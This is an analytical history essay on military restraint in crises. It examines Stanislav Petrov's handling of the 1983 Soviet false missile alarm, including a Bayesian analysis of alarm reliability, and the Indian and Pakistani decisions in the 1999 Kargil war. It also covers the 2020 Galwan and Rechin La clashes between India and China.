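Many accounts say that Petrov did not report the alarm. The obituary *Stanislav Petrov, who averted possible nuclear war, dies at 77* says that he did not report it to his superiors, and Texas Public Radio (2017) says that he did not send the computer's warning up. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". The BBC's 2013 article begins by saying that he decided not to report the alarm, but later describes him calling the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction.

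The call is much better supported. Petrov described it to the Sun Journal in 2004, to Shuster in 2015 and to TASS. Hoffman's book also describes him telephoning his commanders, according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). In an earlier interview with Hoffman, quoted in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), Petrov spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut" and said, "I made a decision, and that was it." A reader could easily take this to mean that he did nothing. Writers have probably also confused not reporting an attack with not reporting at all.

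The alarm might have reached Petrov's superiors even if he had said nothing. Podvig told Korducki that any launch alert moved up the chain of command automatically. Forden and colleagues had already thought this possible, because in Petrov's account the General Staff seems to have been calling him for more information. If so, they already knew about the alarm, and Petrov gave them an experienced officer's opinion to weigh against the computer's top rating.

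### Would anyone have launched?

Podvig thinks Petrov acted with courage but doubts that he prevented a war. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. A warning had to pass through several headquarters between the satellite centre and the political leadership, and false alarms were common enough that each had procedures for checking warnings. If the leaders had taken the warning seriously, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. According to Podvig, the launch order would have followed only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

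The system's design fits this argument. Podvig explains that the Soviet military wanted Oko to detect a large attack that could destroy its ability to retaliate, and did not require it to detect isolated launches. Radars formed a second layer that worked on different physical principles and could track incoming missiles more accurately. If sunlight on a satellite's camera had caused a false alarm, the radars would have found no warheads.

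Lata goes further, saying that Oko was still on trial in 1983 and was not connected to the system for controlling nuclear forces. This conflicts with Podvig, who says Oko entered combat duty in 1982. The two accounts could be reconciled if the military had formally accepted the system but did not yet trust it, although neither man says so.

The danger of the incident depended largely on when the Soviet Union planned to fire. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country launches its missiles while the enemy's are still in the air. Under launch under attack, it waits for the first explosions and then fires whatever has survived. Blair (2014), a former American missile officer who knew Petrov, wrote that the Soviets had followed the United States in adopting launch on warning. Chatham House reports Podvig's view that they had not. Podvig's view seems better grounded, because he spent years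 studying how Soviet forces worked, while Blair made his claim in passing. But Podvig was less certain in 2000, when he and his co-authors called the launch arrangements of the period unclear and the incident "all but disastrous".

Even if Podvig is right about the procedure, a confirmed warning would have reached leaders who already feared an American attack, which would have made it easier to believe. According to a CIA history, the Soviet leadership had concluded in 1981 that nuclear war was more likely than at any earlier time in the Cold War and might begin with an American surprise attack. Soviet intelligence services then began a worldwide search for signs of preparation, and in February 1983 Moscow told its officers abroad that the search had become especially urgent.

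According to the Sun Journal, the leaders would also have had only about 12 minutes to wake up, reach a telephone, understand the report and decide. Petrov thought nobody would have argued with him if he had confirmed the attack. The computer and its supervising officer would then have agreed, and radar could not yet have contradicted them. An empty radar screen a few minutes later should have ended the alarm, but by then his superiors might have issued the preliminary command and removed one of the barriers to a launch.

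Three weeks earlier, a mistake had passed through several layers of Soviet air defence. On 1 September, controllers mistook a Korean airliner for an American reconnaissance aircraft. The fighter pilot who intercepted it reported flashing lights, but this did not worry anyone on the ground, and he received an order to fire. All 269 people aboard died. Launching nuclear missiles is a far larger decision, and the country's leaders would have had to make it themselves. Still, the shooting-down is a reason not to assume that someone above Petrov was certain to notice the error.

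If Petrov had confirmed the warning, the most likely outcome would have been a very frightening quarter of an hour before radar showed no missiles. He reduced the chance of something worse, but nobody can say how large that chance was.

### How the army treated Petrov

The army investigated for about six months. According to Petrov, the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat because it was easier to blame an officer than to admit that the military had rushed a flawed system into service. He received a reprimand for not filling in his logbook during the alarm, when he had an intercom in one hand and a telephone in the other.

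Petrov got no medal. In a 2004 interview quoted by Chatham House, he said that decorating him would have meant punishing others, above all the eminent scientists who had designed the system with billions in funding.

Some retellings exaggerate how badly the army treated Petrov afterward. He told the Sun Journal that the army had denied him further promotion but had not persecuted him, and that he continued to command shifts in the bunker. In 1984 he left the military for a technical division that worked on satellites, and he retired in 1993 to look after his dying wife. The PIR Center claims that the army discharged him for disclosing the incident without permission. That is hard to reconcile with these dates, since the public first heard of the incident nine years after he left the military.

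The South China Morning Post reported that by 2004 Stanislav Petrov was living near Moscow on a pension of $180 a month. In May of that year the Association of World Citizens gave him an award in Moscow, and a second presentation followed at the United Nations. "Foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism," he said in an interview quoted by Russia Matters. He died in May 2017.

### How much an alarm should change an officer's mind

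Petrov's guess of 50-50 can be compared with a calculation. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the chance of an American attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000 and that the warning system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000, but that it now detects only 95 per cent of real attacks. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

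P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The numerator is 0.95 × 0.00001, or 0.0000095. The chance of any alarm, true or false, is that figure plus almost exactly 0.001. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.0094, so the chance of an attack given an alarm is about 0.9 per cent.

If engineers make false alarms a hundred times rarer and change nothing else, the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 49 per cent.

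International tension also affects these figures. If an attack is ten times more likely in a tense year, they become 9 per cent for the older machine and 90 per cent for the better one.

| Chance of attack on a given night | One false alarm per 1,000 nights | One false alarm per 100,000 nights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% | 90% |

The better machine removes 99 of every 100 false alarms, but officers could cancel that improvement by trusting the machine too much. If officers with the older machine wrongly confirm one false alarm in 100, they will send up one false report in 100,000 nights. Officers with the better machine will send up just as many if they have learned to confirm every alarm. Experiments can test whether people stop doubting a machine that is nearly always right.

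On these numbers, Petrov's 50-50 estimate of a real attack was far too high for his unreliable system. He did not need unusual insight to doubt the alarm, because any alarm from that system was probably false. An officer with the more reliable system would have needed a specific reason to doubt one.

### Knowing how the sensor fails

The small number of missiles was a specific reason to doubt the warning. If only 2 per cent of real attacks would start with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would look like this, then the observation is 25 times more likely when the alarm is false. With the better machine, it would lower the chance of attack from 49 per cent to about 4 per cent. This reasoning holds only if the officer is right about how the enemy would attack. Soviet leaders feared an American first strike meant to kill them before they could respond, and such a strike might have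 begun with a small number of missiles.

Knowledge of the sensor is a safer guide, because light and clouds behave the same way whatever anyone plans. It also changes how much weight five reported launches should carry. The errors had a common cause, so once the Sun, the clouds and the satellite had lined up, further false reports were quite likely. If each report had instead been an independent error with a chance of 1 in 1,000, five in a row would have been practically impossible, and a real attack would have been the only sensible explanation. The computer's many checks were not independent either, since they all examined the same light. Passing them showed that the signal looked very much like an exhaust plume, but a bright enough reflection could look like one too.

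Checking an alarm against a second satellite helps only if that satellite would not make the same mistake. According to Chatham House, Petrov compared the alarm with data from other Oko satellites, and they matched. This fits poorly with the explanation by Forden and colleagues, in which one satellite was in exactly the position to catch reflections. Another satellite may have been close enough to catch the same reflections, or Petrov may have misremembered.

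Radar was a much better check because clouds over Montana could not affect it. Suppose radar would miss one real attack in 20 and show nothing on 99 out of 100 quiet nights. Fifteen minutes after an alarm from the better machine, an empty radar screen would cut the chance of attack from 49 per cent to about 5 per cent. The satellites gave the leadership roughly 15 extra minutes, and waiting for the radar was one of the best ways to use that time. Some proposals for built-in delay would make this wait mandatory.

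Petrov did not know about the reflections, but he knew from working on the computer that the system made mistakes. He also had some idea of what a normal alert should look like, which is why a perfect score bothered him. Chatham House, in discussing gut feeling, points out that expert intuition tends to be better than a layperson's when it rests on this kind of experience. An officer who had only seen the finished display would have had less reason to doubt the alert.

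Programmers could have written some of Petrov's reasoning into the software, such as a rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike, but they could not have added a rule about reflections at the equinox before anybody had noticed the problem. Oko's satellites had been in position to watch the American missile fields only since early 1981, so the system had been through just two autumn equinoxes before the one that caused the alarm. Forden and colleagues wrote that by 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of records of natural events that could give its sensors false readings.

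## The Kargil war, 1999

In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, the de facto boundary between India and Pakistan in Kashmir, and dug in on mountain ridges above the Indian town of Kargil. India fought for more than two months to remove them. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. On 25 May, the day before Indian aircraft first attacked, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told the head of the air force that its aircraft must not cross the line, even while attacking targets on India's side.

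Unlike Arkhipov and Petrov, Indian commanders at Kargil did not have to work out whether an attack was happening. They also knew roughly where the attackers' supplies came from, but had orders not to go there. Pilots and infantrymen ran extra risks because of this rule, and some senior officers still think it was a mistake.

### The incursion and the fighting

Relations had seemed to be improving. In February 1999 Vajpayee met Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, in Lahore, and they signed a declaration in favour of peace. But according to *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026), Pakistan had begun preparing for the incursion before the previous winter.

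The Indian Army left its highest posts empty in the worst winter months. Lambeth (2012), in *Airpower at 18,000’*, puts the first Pakistani crossings in March, while Ganguly and Warren (2025), in *Escalation Risks Rising?*, date the incursions to late April. Lambeth estimates that Pakistani troops occupied about 130 outposts on the Indian side before local shepherds noticed them on 3 May. Most of the troops came from the Northern Light Infantry, and many wore civilian clothes to look like Kashmiri militants. The ridges they held were 4,300 to 5,500 metres high and overlooked the road that supplied Indian troops in Ladakh and on the Siachen glacier.

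Pakistan's government said that the men were militants and that its army was not involved. In late May, Indian intelligence intercepted two telephone calls between the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, who was visiting Beijing, and his chief of general staff. The calls showed that the army had planned the operation.

Indian infantry retook the Tololing ridge on 13 June and Tiger Hill on 4 July. Sharif was in Washington that day to ask President Clinton for help, but Clinton told him to withdraw. The fighting ended on 26 July. India's army counted 471 soldiers killed. Indian sources put Pakistan's dead at more than 700, while Pakistan's army published a list of 453 names in 2010.

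### A plan known to four generals

Lieutenant General Shahid Aziz, who headed the analysis wing of Pakistan's main intelligence service in 1999, later told Dawn that Kargil was a "four-man show". The four were Musharraf, his chief of general staff Mohammad Aziz Khan, the corps commander Mahmud Ahmed, and Javed Hassan, who commanded the troops in the north. Most other senior commanders, including the general in charge of military operations, knew nothing about the operation at first. Shahid Aziz learned of it only because the Indians sounded alarmed in intercepted radio messages and he sent two officers to find out why.

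He thought the planners had misjudged how India would respond, and said he could have given them his analysis if they had asked. The Pakistani air force's director of operations during the war, whom Lambeth quotes, similarly complained of a "closed-loop thought process" among army officers who did not understand what an air force could do. Because the four generals kept the plan secret, colleagues who might have talked them out of it had no chance to do so.

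Accounts differ on how much Sharif knew. He has said that he learned of the incursion when Vajpayee telephoned him in May. But Dawn's *The making of the Kargil disaster*, an extract from a book by the journalist Nasim Zehra, describes a detailed military briefing for Sharif on 17 May, a week before the call that Sood describes. Shahid Aziz suspected that Sharif was partly informed.

On some accounts, the forward units went further than even the four generals had intended. Indian Defence Review reports that the army sent two captains and a sergeant across the line in December 1998 to look around, without giving them an objective. Zehra and other writers in both countries describe the later advance as "mission creep". The Indian posts were empty, so little prevented a patrol that had reached one ridge from going on to the next. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for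 it. In 2004 Shahid Aziz, by then chief of general staff, asked each battalion for details of what had gone wrong, and Musharraf angrily ordered him to stop.

If these accounts are right, junior officers' initiative helped turn a limited land grab into a war. Each extra post made it harder to believe that the intruders were militants, and harder for India to ignore the incursion.

### Tipnis waits for the cabinet

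Air Chief Marshal Anil Tipnis, the head of India's air force, held back on his own initiative in the first weeks. On 11 May the army asked the air force for armed helicopters. Tipnis objected that they would be "sitting ducks" for shoulder-fired missiles. He also insisted that the cabinet approve any air attack first, because nobody could predict how Pakistan would respond. The army's vice chief, Lieutenant General Chandrashekhar, replied that only fighters needed political approval and that the two services could agree on helicopters between themselves. Tipnis says in *25 Years of Kargil* that he sympathised but would not give way.

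At a meeting on 18 May, ministers also decided to wait. The foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, argued that using the air force would internationalise the conflict, and the prime minister agreed to hold it back for the time being. The Wire, which returned to the episode after India acknowledged losing jets in the May 2025 conflict, quotes another of Singh's reasons: the public notices the loss of one aircraft more than the loss of an infantry platoon, so a shot-down jet could make a small war harder to contain.

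Lieutenant General Harwant Singh, a former army vice chief, later attacked Tipnis for the delay and called his fear of escalation baseless. An air force officer who had helped to prepare the campaign told Lambeth that Tipnis had overstressed the danger. However, Tipnis was responsible for only about a week of the delay, because the decision was the cabinet's from 18 May. The army had told the service chiefs on 16 May that it could continue alone. The air force used the time to photograph the ridges and practise firing at high altitude.

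Tipnis did give way about the helicopters on 24 May, after the army chief, General Ved Malik, stormed out of a meeting saying that he would "go it alone". Tipnis followed him into the corridor and promised him the helicopters. Tipnis writes that he did this against his better judgement, to save relations between the services. On 28 May, a missile brought down an armed Mi-17 that had no flares to decoy it, killing all four crew members. The air force did not use helicopters to attack again during the war.

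### What the rule cost

At the decisive cabinet meeting on 25 May, Tipnis asked permission to cross the Line of Control while attacking targets on the Indian side. Vajpayee straightened in his chair and replied, "Please don't cross the LoC. No, no crossing the LoC."

Tipnis had asked because a fast jet needs a lot of room to turn. A pilot attacking a small post on a mountainside must approach across the valley, often sees the target only at the last moment, and then must pull out of a dive in thin air, which takes more height than near sea level. The easiest way in or out might lie over Pakistani-held territory. Jaswant Singh wrote that the ban left only two routes, both "extremely narrow funnels". Lambeth adds that some of the permitted headings were unsafe, since a pilot who turned into the wrong valley might not have room to turn round or power to climb out.

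Pakistani missiles made the problem worse. After the first losses, the Indian Air Force kept its fighters 1,800 to 2,400 metres above the ridges in daylight. Aircraft turn more widely at that height, so pilots could no longer attack some targets without crossing the Line of Control. Their unguided bombs also became less accurate.

India lost two fighters on 27 May, but it is hard to blame the rule for either loss. One pilot's engine failed after he made a third attack against orders and fired his rockets outside the permitted limits. The other pilot flew low to look for him, and a missile hit his jet. A Pakistani spokesman claimed that both jets had crossed the line. Pilots could have crossed it by accident, because nothing on the ground marked it and a mistake of a few seconds could take a jet several kilometres too far. Tipnis had warned ministers of this risk before the campaign began.

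The infantry probably suffered most from the ban on crossing the Line of Control. Lambeth argues that the air force could otherwise have cut the Pakistani supply lines, especially around the town of Skardu, and spared the army its uphill frontal assaults. Harwant Singh complained that the army chief had "acquiesced to troops being condemned to frontal attacks". Admiral Arun Prakash, a former head of the navy, told Lambeth that India should have widened the war and blockaded Pakistan by sea.

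Nobody can say how many of the 471 dead would have lived in a wider campaign. The air force found important supply targets on the Indian side. On 17 June, Mirage fighters destroyed the main Pakistani depot at Muntho Dhalo, killing or wounding more than 100 men by Tipnis's estimate and as many as 300 by another. Bombing Skardu might have shortened the fighting, but it might also have brought in Pakistan's air force and caused many more deaths elsewhere. Critics of the rule tend to leave out such deaths when they count the lives a wider campaign could have saved on the ridges.

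The rule made it easier for Pakistan to keep its air force out, and Lambeth thinks it may well have been the reason Pakistan did. Air Marshal Vinod Patney, who commanded the Indian air campaign, gave part of the credit to the fighters he kept on patrol along a much longer stretch of the border to show that he was ready for a bigger war. He compared this to throwing down a glove that nobody picked up. Pakistan also could hardly send jets to defend men it claimed not to control.

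### An exception Vajpayee had not approved

Tipnis loosened the rule within hours of receiving it. In his orders for the campaign, he allowed fighters protecting the bombers to chase Pakistani aircraft across the line if they were already in combat. He admits he didn't ask Vajpayee about this because it "was not the right moment". A week earlier, Vajpayee had agreed that ground troops could pursue the intruders in the Kargil area, and Tipnis felt that this more or less covered pilots too.

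In effect, Tipnis had given junior pilots advance permission to take the war into Pakistani airspace. He had good military reasons, because an escort that must turn back at the Line of Control is at a disadvantage against an opponent that can cross it. But although he had earlier insisted on cabinet approval for helicopter attacks, he made this exception without the cabinet's knowledge.

No pilot is known to have used the permission. Pakistani F-16s usually stayed 16 to 32 kilometres behind the line but sometimes came within 13 kilometres of the fighting. Pilots on both sides occasionally locked their fire-control radars onto each other, the last step before firing a missile. In NDTV's *I Locked Onto A Pakistani F-16 For 30 Seconds* (2024), the Indian Mirage pilot Raghu Nambiar describes holding a lock on an F-16 for about 30 seconds. The F-16 turned away. The Indian jets could have fired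 if threatened, so the outcome depended partly on the Pakistani pilot's choice to leave.

### The Jaguar and the base at Gultari

One incident involving the rule became widely known only in July 2017, when the *Indian Express* reported on an Indian government document it had obtained. Business Standard's *IAF almost dropped a bomb on Nawaz Sharif, Musharraf during Kargil* summarises the report. At about 8.45 on the morning of 24 June 1999, an Indian Jaguar aimed its targeting laser at Gultari, a Pakistani army base across the Line of Control, so that a second Jaguar could bomb it. An air commodore, who is said to have been in the air, told the pilot not to hit the base, and the bomb fell on the Indian side. Sharif and Musharraf were visiting Gultari at the time, but the crew of the first Jaguar did not know this.

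According to another summary of the same report, Zee News' *Pakistan PM Nawaz Sharif, Pervez Musharraf had narrow escape during Kargil War*, the pilot himself decided not to bomb because the two leaders were there. That is much less likely, because if the first crew were unaware of the visitors, it is hard to see how the second pilot could have known about them. The Line of Control was reason enough for an officer to stop the attack, whether or not he knew who was at the base.

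Some of the background is consistent with this account. Indian engineers had been adapting both Jaguars and Mirages to carry laser pods, and on the same day Mirages dropped India's first laser-guided bombs in combat, on Tiger Hill. A pod could pick out a target about 19 kilometres away, and the Mirages released their bombs from about 8 kilometres, so a pilot could hit a base across the Line of Control without flying over it. Vajpayee spoke of aircraft crossing the line, but he would very probably not have allowed a bomb to cross it either.

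The senior participants' accounts give the story little support. Tipnis was also in the air that day, watching the Tiger Hill attack from the back seat of a Mirage. His long memoir of the campaign, first published in 2006, describes that flight in detail but does not mention Gultari. Patney told Lambeth that India used only two laser-guided bombs in the war, both on Tiger Hill. If the Jaguar's bomb was laser-guided, as the first aircraft's laser suggests, Patney's count excludes it. A history of the Indian Air Force that Lambeth cites counts nine, one of them dropped by a Jaguar. That could be the Gultari bomb, but the total does not show where it fell.

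The Tiger Hill attack and the order not to cross the line are both well documented. The rest of the Gultari story depends on one newspaper's account of one document. A Jaguar probably aimed at a target beyond the line, and its partner's bomb probably did not hit it. It is less certain that an air commodore stopped the attack, since neither Tipnis nor Patney confirms it and the press summaries disagree. It is also unclear why the Jaguars were aiming at Gultari. Business Standard calls the base the "original target", which suggests that somebody had assigned it, but a mistake over map references is also possible, since Tipnis writes that the air force had persistent trouble converting the army's map grids into its own.

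### What a bomb on Gultari might have led to

A bomb that killed Sharif would have removed the Pakistani leader who was trying hardest to end the war. Bruce Riedel, Clinton's adviser on South Asia, recalled that Sharif was "increasingly desperate" for a way out by the end of June. If Musharraf had died too, Pakistan would have lost its head of government and its army chief on the same morning. Their successors would probably have assumed that India had meant to kill the two men.

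Riedel has also written that American intelligence detected Pakistani plans to introduce nuclear weapons during the war. Sood thinks the Americans may have had satellite pictures of activity at a missile test range and at an air base with nuclear-capable aircraft. But the political scientist Vipin Narang found the evidence ambiguous, and both Musharraf and the Indian government denied having moved nuclear weapons. A country at war might also move missiles just to protect them. In public, Pakistan's foreign secretary said on 30 May that the country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal", but two days later a spokesman said the foreign secretary had not meant nuclear weapons.

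The evidence is therefore too weak to show that a crossing would have brought the two countries close to a nuclear exchange. A wider conventional war was a more immediate danger. Patney was holding aircraft in reserve for such a war, and the Indian navy had moved ships into the northern Arabian Sea, ready to blockade Karachi. Sharif later said that Pakistan had only enough fuel for six days of full-scale war. With so little fuel, its government might have felt pressed to escalate quickly or give up.

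### Whose restraint it was

The restraint at Kargil was mostly Vajpayee's, and it limited where India fought rather than when. Indian forces were barred from crossing the Line of Control, but their guns fired more than 250,000 rounds, and their aircraft attacked throughout the campaign except when the weather stopped them. The pilots and soldiers are among those who keep to a rule against force under provocation. They did not have to decide whether crossing was wise, but they had to keep obeying the ban while missiles were fired from the ridges and their friends were dying. One of the two fighter pilots who came down on 27 May survived his ejection and was then shot by his captors, and the ban still remained in force.

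The officers still had some discretion. Tipnis delayed air attacks until ministers had approved them, then widened the pilots' permission without consulting the ministers. If the Gultari report is accurate, the air commodore also mattered, because somebody had to notice where the bomb was going before the rule made in Delhi could be applied. But another officer who knew the target's position would have had the same order to apply. Applying it did not require Petrov's knowledge of a faulty sensor, Arkhipov's influence over an angry captain, or any idea that the prime minister of Pakistan was on the ground below.

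## Galwan and Rechin La, 2020

In the summer of 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers confronted each other at several places in eastern Ladakh, a high desert region next to Tibet. On the night of 15 June, they fought in the Galwan valley with clubs, stones and fists. Both sides had guns, but nobody fired one. Twenty Indians and at least four Chinese died. On 31 August, Chinese tanks drove towards Rechin La, a pass that Indian troops had just occupied, and General Manoj Naravane, the head of the Indian army, had to decide whether to shell the tanks.

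At Kargil, Vajpayee could forbid his forces to cross the Line of Control because India and Pakistan had agreed on maps showing where it ran. India and China have no such agreement about the Line of Actual Control, the de facto boundary between them. Each army patrols up to where its own government places the line, so patrols regularly meet on ground that both countries claim. Naravane said in October 2026 that clashes would continue along the 3,500-kilometre boundary, according to Webindia123's *Galwan showed military solution to boundary dispute is off the table* (2026).

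### The agreements of 1996 and 2005

India and China agreed in 1996 not to use guns in these disputes. Article VI, which Firstpost quotes, begins "Neither side shall open fire". It also bans hazardous chemicals, blasting, and hunting "with guns or explosives within two kilometers from the line of actual control". The references to hunting and blasting suggest that the drafters were worried about accidents as well as attacks, since a patrol might mistake a hunter's shot for an ambush. The rule is also easy to apply on disputed ground, because two patrols that disagree by a few hundred metres about where the line is can still agree that they are within two kilometres of it.

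*Modalities for the Implementation of Confidence Building Measures in the Military Field*, a 2005 protocol between the Governments of India and China, requires patrols that meet to stop what they are doing, advance no further and return to their bases at the same time. They must then inform their headquarters and, if necessary, the two sides hold a border meeting or consult through diplomats. Neither side may use or threaten force, or put up marks or signs on the spot. A soldier who attacks with a club therefore breaks the protocol, even if he obeys the 1996 ban on gunfire.

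Officers hold the border meetings at fixed points, including the Spanggur Gap, just below Rechin La. Together with diplomacy, these meetings had worked fairly well. The standoffs in 2013, 2014 and 2015 that Carnegie India (2023) examined all ended without deaths, although neither government published the terms.

Naravane thinks the system became weaker in 2020. His memoir, *Four Stars of Destiny*, is known only from excerpts, many of them summarised by the journalist Balachandran, because the defence ministry has not cleared it for publication. According to Naravane, diplomats had led the negotiations in earlier standoffs, but in 2020 India accepted a Chinese proposal for talks between senior generals. The two sides did not sign minutes until the ninth round, in January 2021. Until then the generals reached agreements only "in principle", and each side could remember them differently.

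### Two tents by the river

The dispute at Galwan was about a small piece of flat ground where a seasonal stream joins the river, about a kilometre short of what the Indian army calls Patrolling Point 14. Indian patrols passed through it on their way up the valley. In May 2020, after local commanders had met there and agreed to restore the earlier positions, the Chinese asked to pitch two tents for the night because their base was far away. The Indian commander said he would have to ask his superiors. The Chinese pretended to leave, then came back and put up the tents anyway.

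Naravane refused permission the next morning, but by then the tents were standing. Northern Command, which is responsible for Ladakh, told him not to worry, because the river would flood the site in summer and the army could get it vacated at any time. Army headquarters kept asking for the tents to be removed, but they stayed for about a month.

On 6 June, senior generals from both sides agreed in principle to pull back from Patrolling Point 14 and two other places. Indian soldiers lost patience before the Chinese had finished leaving. On 14 June they pulled down one of the tents and set fire to it, ThePrint reported.

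### The night of 15 June

On 15 June, Colonel Santosh Babu, who commanded the 16th Battalion of the Bihar Regiment, agreed with his Chinese counterpart to keep to the terms of 6 June, under which the Chinese would remove their post. At about seven in the evening, Babu went up with a small party to see whether they had done so. Someone had to check in person because India had not yet installed the surveillance and AI tools it now uses in the area.

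Accounts of the next few hours differ even within India. In Naravane's version, India had decided to pitch its own tents nearby, and the Chinese reacted violently when Indian troops tried. Babu went forward to calm things down, and the Chinese attacked his party. *The Inside Story Of Ladakh Face-Off* (Aroor and Negi, 2020) draws on conversations with Indian soldiers in the area and describes three separate brawls. It reports that some of the Chinese troops did not normally serve there, and that a young Indian team decided to cross the Line of Actual Control "to square things up".

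After dark both armies sent reinforcements. Banerjee, writing the next day, put the numbers at more than 900 on each side. The men hit each other with batons and clubs, threw stones and rolled rocks down the slopes. The Chinese had a better track and could bring troops forward in armoured carriers, which Naravane says turned the fight in their favour.

The violence was not constant. An extract published by Penguin India describes an Indian medic, Naik Deepak, bandaging a young Chinese soldier with a bleeding head wound while a much larger Chinese force approached.

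The Indian army first announced three deaths, including Babu's. That night it announced 17 more, of men who had been critically injured and then exposed to sub-zero temperatures, according to The Quint's *Force of 250 Chinese Troops Attacked Indian Soldiers*. Naravane writes that 15 men died from a combination of injuries and hypothermia after returning to base. Slow evacuation and the cold may therefore have killed many who would have survived the same injuries elsewhere. Another 76 Indians were hurt, Liu reported, and the Chinese released their last ten prisoners, four of them officers, after three days.

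China at first admitted no deaths. In February 2021 it acknowledged four and honoured the men. Carnegie India puts the figure at five or more. Kashmir Life's *Ladakh, What Actually Happened In Galwan Valley* summarises an Indian television report that claimed 16. According to The Wire, Naravane argues that the Chinese must have suffered badly, because Indian prisoners saw them pull several bodies out of the river and were beaten again each time. The beatings show how angry the Chinese soldiers were but are weak evidence of how many died.

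### Each government blamed the other

On 17 June India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told his Chinese counterpart that China had planned the action and was directly responsible for the casualties. Two days later the Chinese spokesman Zhao Lijian blamed India. According to International Business Times India, he said that the whole valley was on China's side of the line, that Indian troops had broken the agreement of 6 June, and that they had violently attacked Chinese officers and soldiers who came to negotiate. China's ambassador said that India had "completely instigated" the incident, in an interview published by the Chinese Foreign Ministry (*Sun Weidong gives Interview to Press Trust of India*, 2020). In a statement published by the Embassy of India, Berlin (2020), India replied that its troops knew exactly where the line ran and had never taken any action across it.

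Prime Minister Narendra Modi then undercut India's case by telling an all-party meeting on 19 June that nobody had intruded into Indian territory. China quoted this abroad to support its own version of events.

There is evidence against both governments. The Chinese pitched the tents without permission, and in May their soldiers had arrived at another disputed site, Pangong lake, with riot shields and clubs studded with barbed wire, so they plausibly expected to fight. But Indian soldiers burned a tent the day before the clash, and Aroor and Negi, whose account comes from the Indian side, write that a group of them chose to cross the line for revenge. Whoever struck first on 15 June, the soldiers no longer trusted each other enough to check a withdrawal peacefully.

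### Why the soldiers did not shoot

India's foreign ministry attributed the absence of gunfire to the 1996 and 2005 agreements, which probably explain much of it. Patrols had argued and shoved each other along the line for years under a ban on firing, so soldiers on both sides knew the rule and expected the other side to keep it. Babu's men didn't use their rifles even after they saw their commander killed, and the Chinese also lost men without firing.

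The men also had practical reasons not to fire. In a crowded fight at night, a man who fired might have hit his own side. Both sides knew the other was armed, so the first shot would probably have brought return fire at very short range. These reasons would have been weaker for the reinforcements, who arrived from a distance and could have fired before joining in, but they did not fire either.

The restraint was partial, since the soldiers used force despite the rule against it but did not use guns. They evidently kept to a clear ban on one kind of weapon even when they were too angry to follow the protocol's instructions about courtesy and returning to base. But the ban may also have made it seem safer to start a fight. A patrol that expects to be shot will usually keep its distance, whereas one that expects pushing and blows can walk up and start fighting. The clubs at Pangong suggest that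 the Chinese army had already prepared to fight within the limits of the 1996 rule.

Gunfire would almost certainly have made the night worse. With hundreds of armed men in a narrow valley, far more than 24 people could easily have died, and both governments would have found it harder to return to talks. Commanders met again on 22 June, a week after the fight.

### New rules and the first shots

India loosened its rules of engagement within days. A source told ThePrint on 20 June that the commander on the ground would now decide what tactics to use against aggression and was no longer barred from "taking certain kinds of tactical decisions".

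The change was narrow in practice. According to Balachandran, the government still did not approve of firing first to deter the Chinese. Only a group of soldiers whose physical safety was threatened could fire. This amounted to limited pre-delegation, since soldiers under attack no longer had to ask permission to fire, but the government kept control over starting a larger battle.

The rule soon mattered because India went on the offensive. After about a month of secret, government-approved planning, Indian troops took a series of unoccupied heights south of Pangong lake on the night of 29 August. The force included army commandos and the Special Frontier Force, which consists largely of Tibetan refugees. According to ThePrint's *August 29-30, 2020*, Chinese troops had climbed two nearby features first, and a race for the passes followed. India won the race, and its soldiers could look down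 on the Chinese garrison at Moldo from Rechin La and the neighbouring heights of the Kailash Range.

The Indians laid barbed wire about 50 metres in front of their new positions and treated it as the point at which they would fire in self-defence. A frightened soldier could judge whether someone was crossing the wire more easily than he could judge an invisible boundary or an opponent's intentions. On the range, a Chinese company came within 35 metres of one unit's defences, fired two rounds into the air and demanded their removal. When the Chinese tried to cross the wire, the Indians fired three shots and the Chinese withdrew. Naravane says this happened the day before the tanks came, and that the media missed it because so few shots were fired.

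More shooting followed on 7 September, when each army accused the other of firing into the air near the same heights. Nobody was hurt. For more than four decades neither side had admitted to firing there, but troops could now use warning shots in a dispute.

### The tanks at Rechin La

At 8.15 on the evening of 31 August, Lieutenant General Yogesh Joshi, head of Northern Command, telephoned Naravane in Delhi. Four Chinese tanks with infantry were moving slowly up the track to Rechin La. The Indians had fired a warning flare, without effect. Naravane's orders were not to open fire "till cleared from the very top", as he recalls in ThePrint's *‘Nearing breaking point’*.

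Over the next half-hour, Naravane telephoned the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, the foreign minister, the national security adviser and the chief of defence staff, and asked each of them, "What are my orders?" At 9.10 Joshi reported that the tanks were less than a kilometre from the top. Naravane rang the defence minister again at 9.25 and still got no clear answer.

Meanwhile the Chinese commander, Major General Liu Lin, had sent a message on the hotline between the two armies. Liu suggested that both sides stop moving and that the local commanders meet at the pass at 9.30 the next morning. Naravane passed this on to Delhi's civilian leaders at 10 o'clock. Ten minutes later Joshi called to say that the tanks had started moving again and were about 500 metres away. He recommended stopping them with medium artillery, which was ready to fire.

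Naravane says in The Week's *Former Army chief Naravane's memoir reveals 'hot potato' moment in India-China conflict* (2026) that he was now caught between a command that wanted to fire "with all possible means" and a government that had not given him clear orders. At about 10.30 the defence minister called back. He had spoken to Modi, who considered it a purely military decision, and he told Naravane, "Jo uchit samjho, woh karo" (do whatever you deem appropriate).

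Naravane says he sat silently for a few minutes, looking at the maps on his wall. Daily Excelsior's *Do whatever you deem appropriate* reports his thoughts, which were mostly about the country rather than the pass. India was in the middle of the Covid pandemic and its economy was faltering. He wondered whether the army could get spare parts in a long war, which countries would support India, and whether Pakistan might join in on China's side. He writes that the army was ready, "but did I really want to start a war?"

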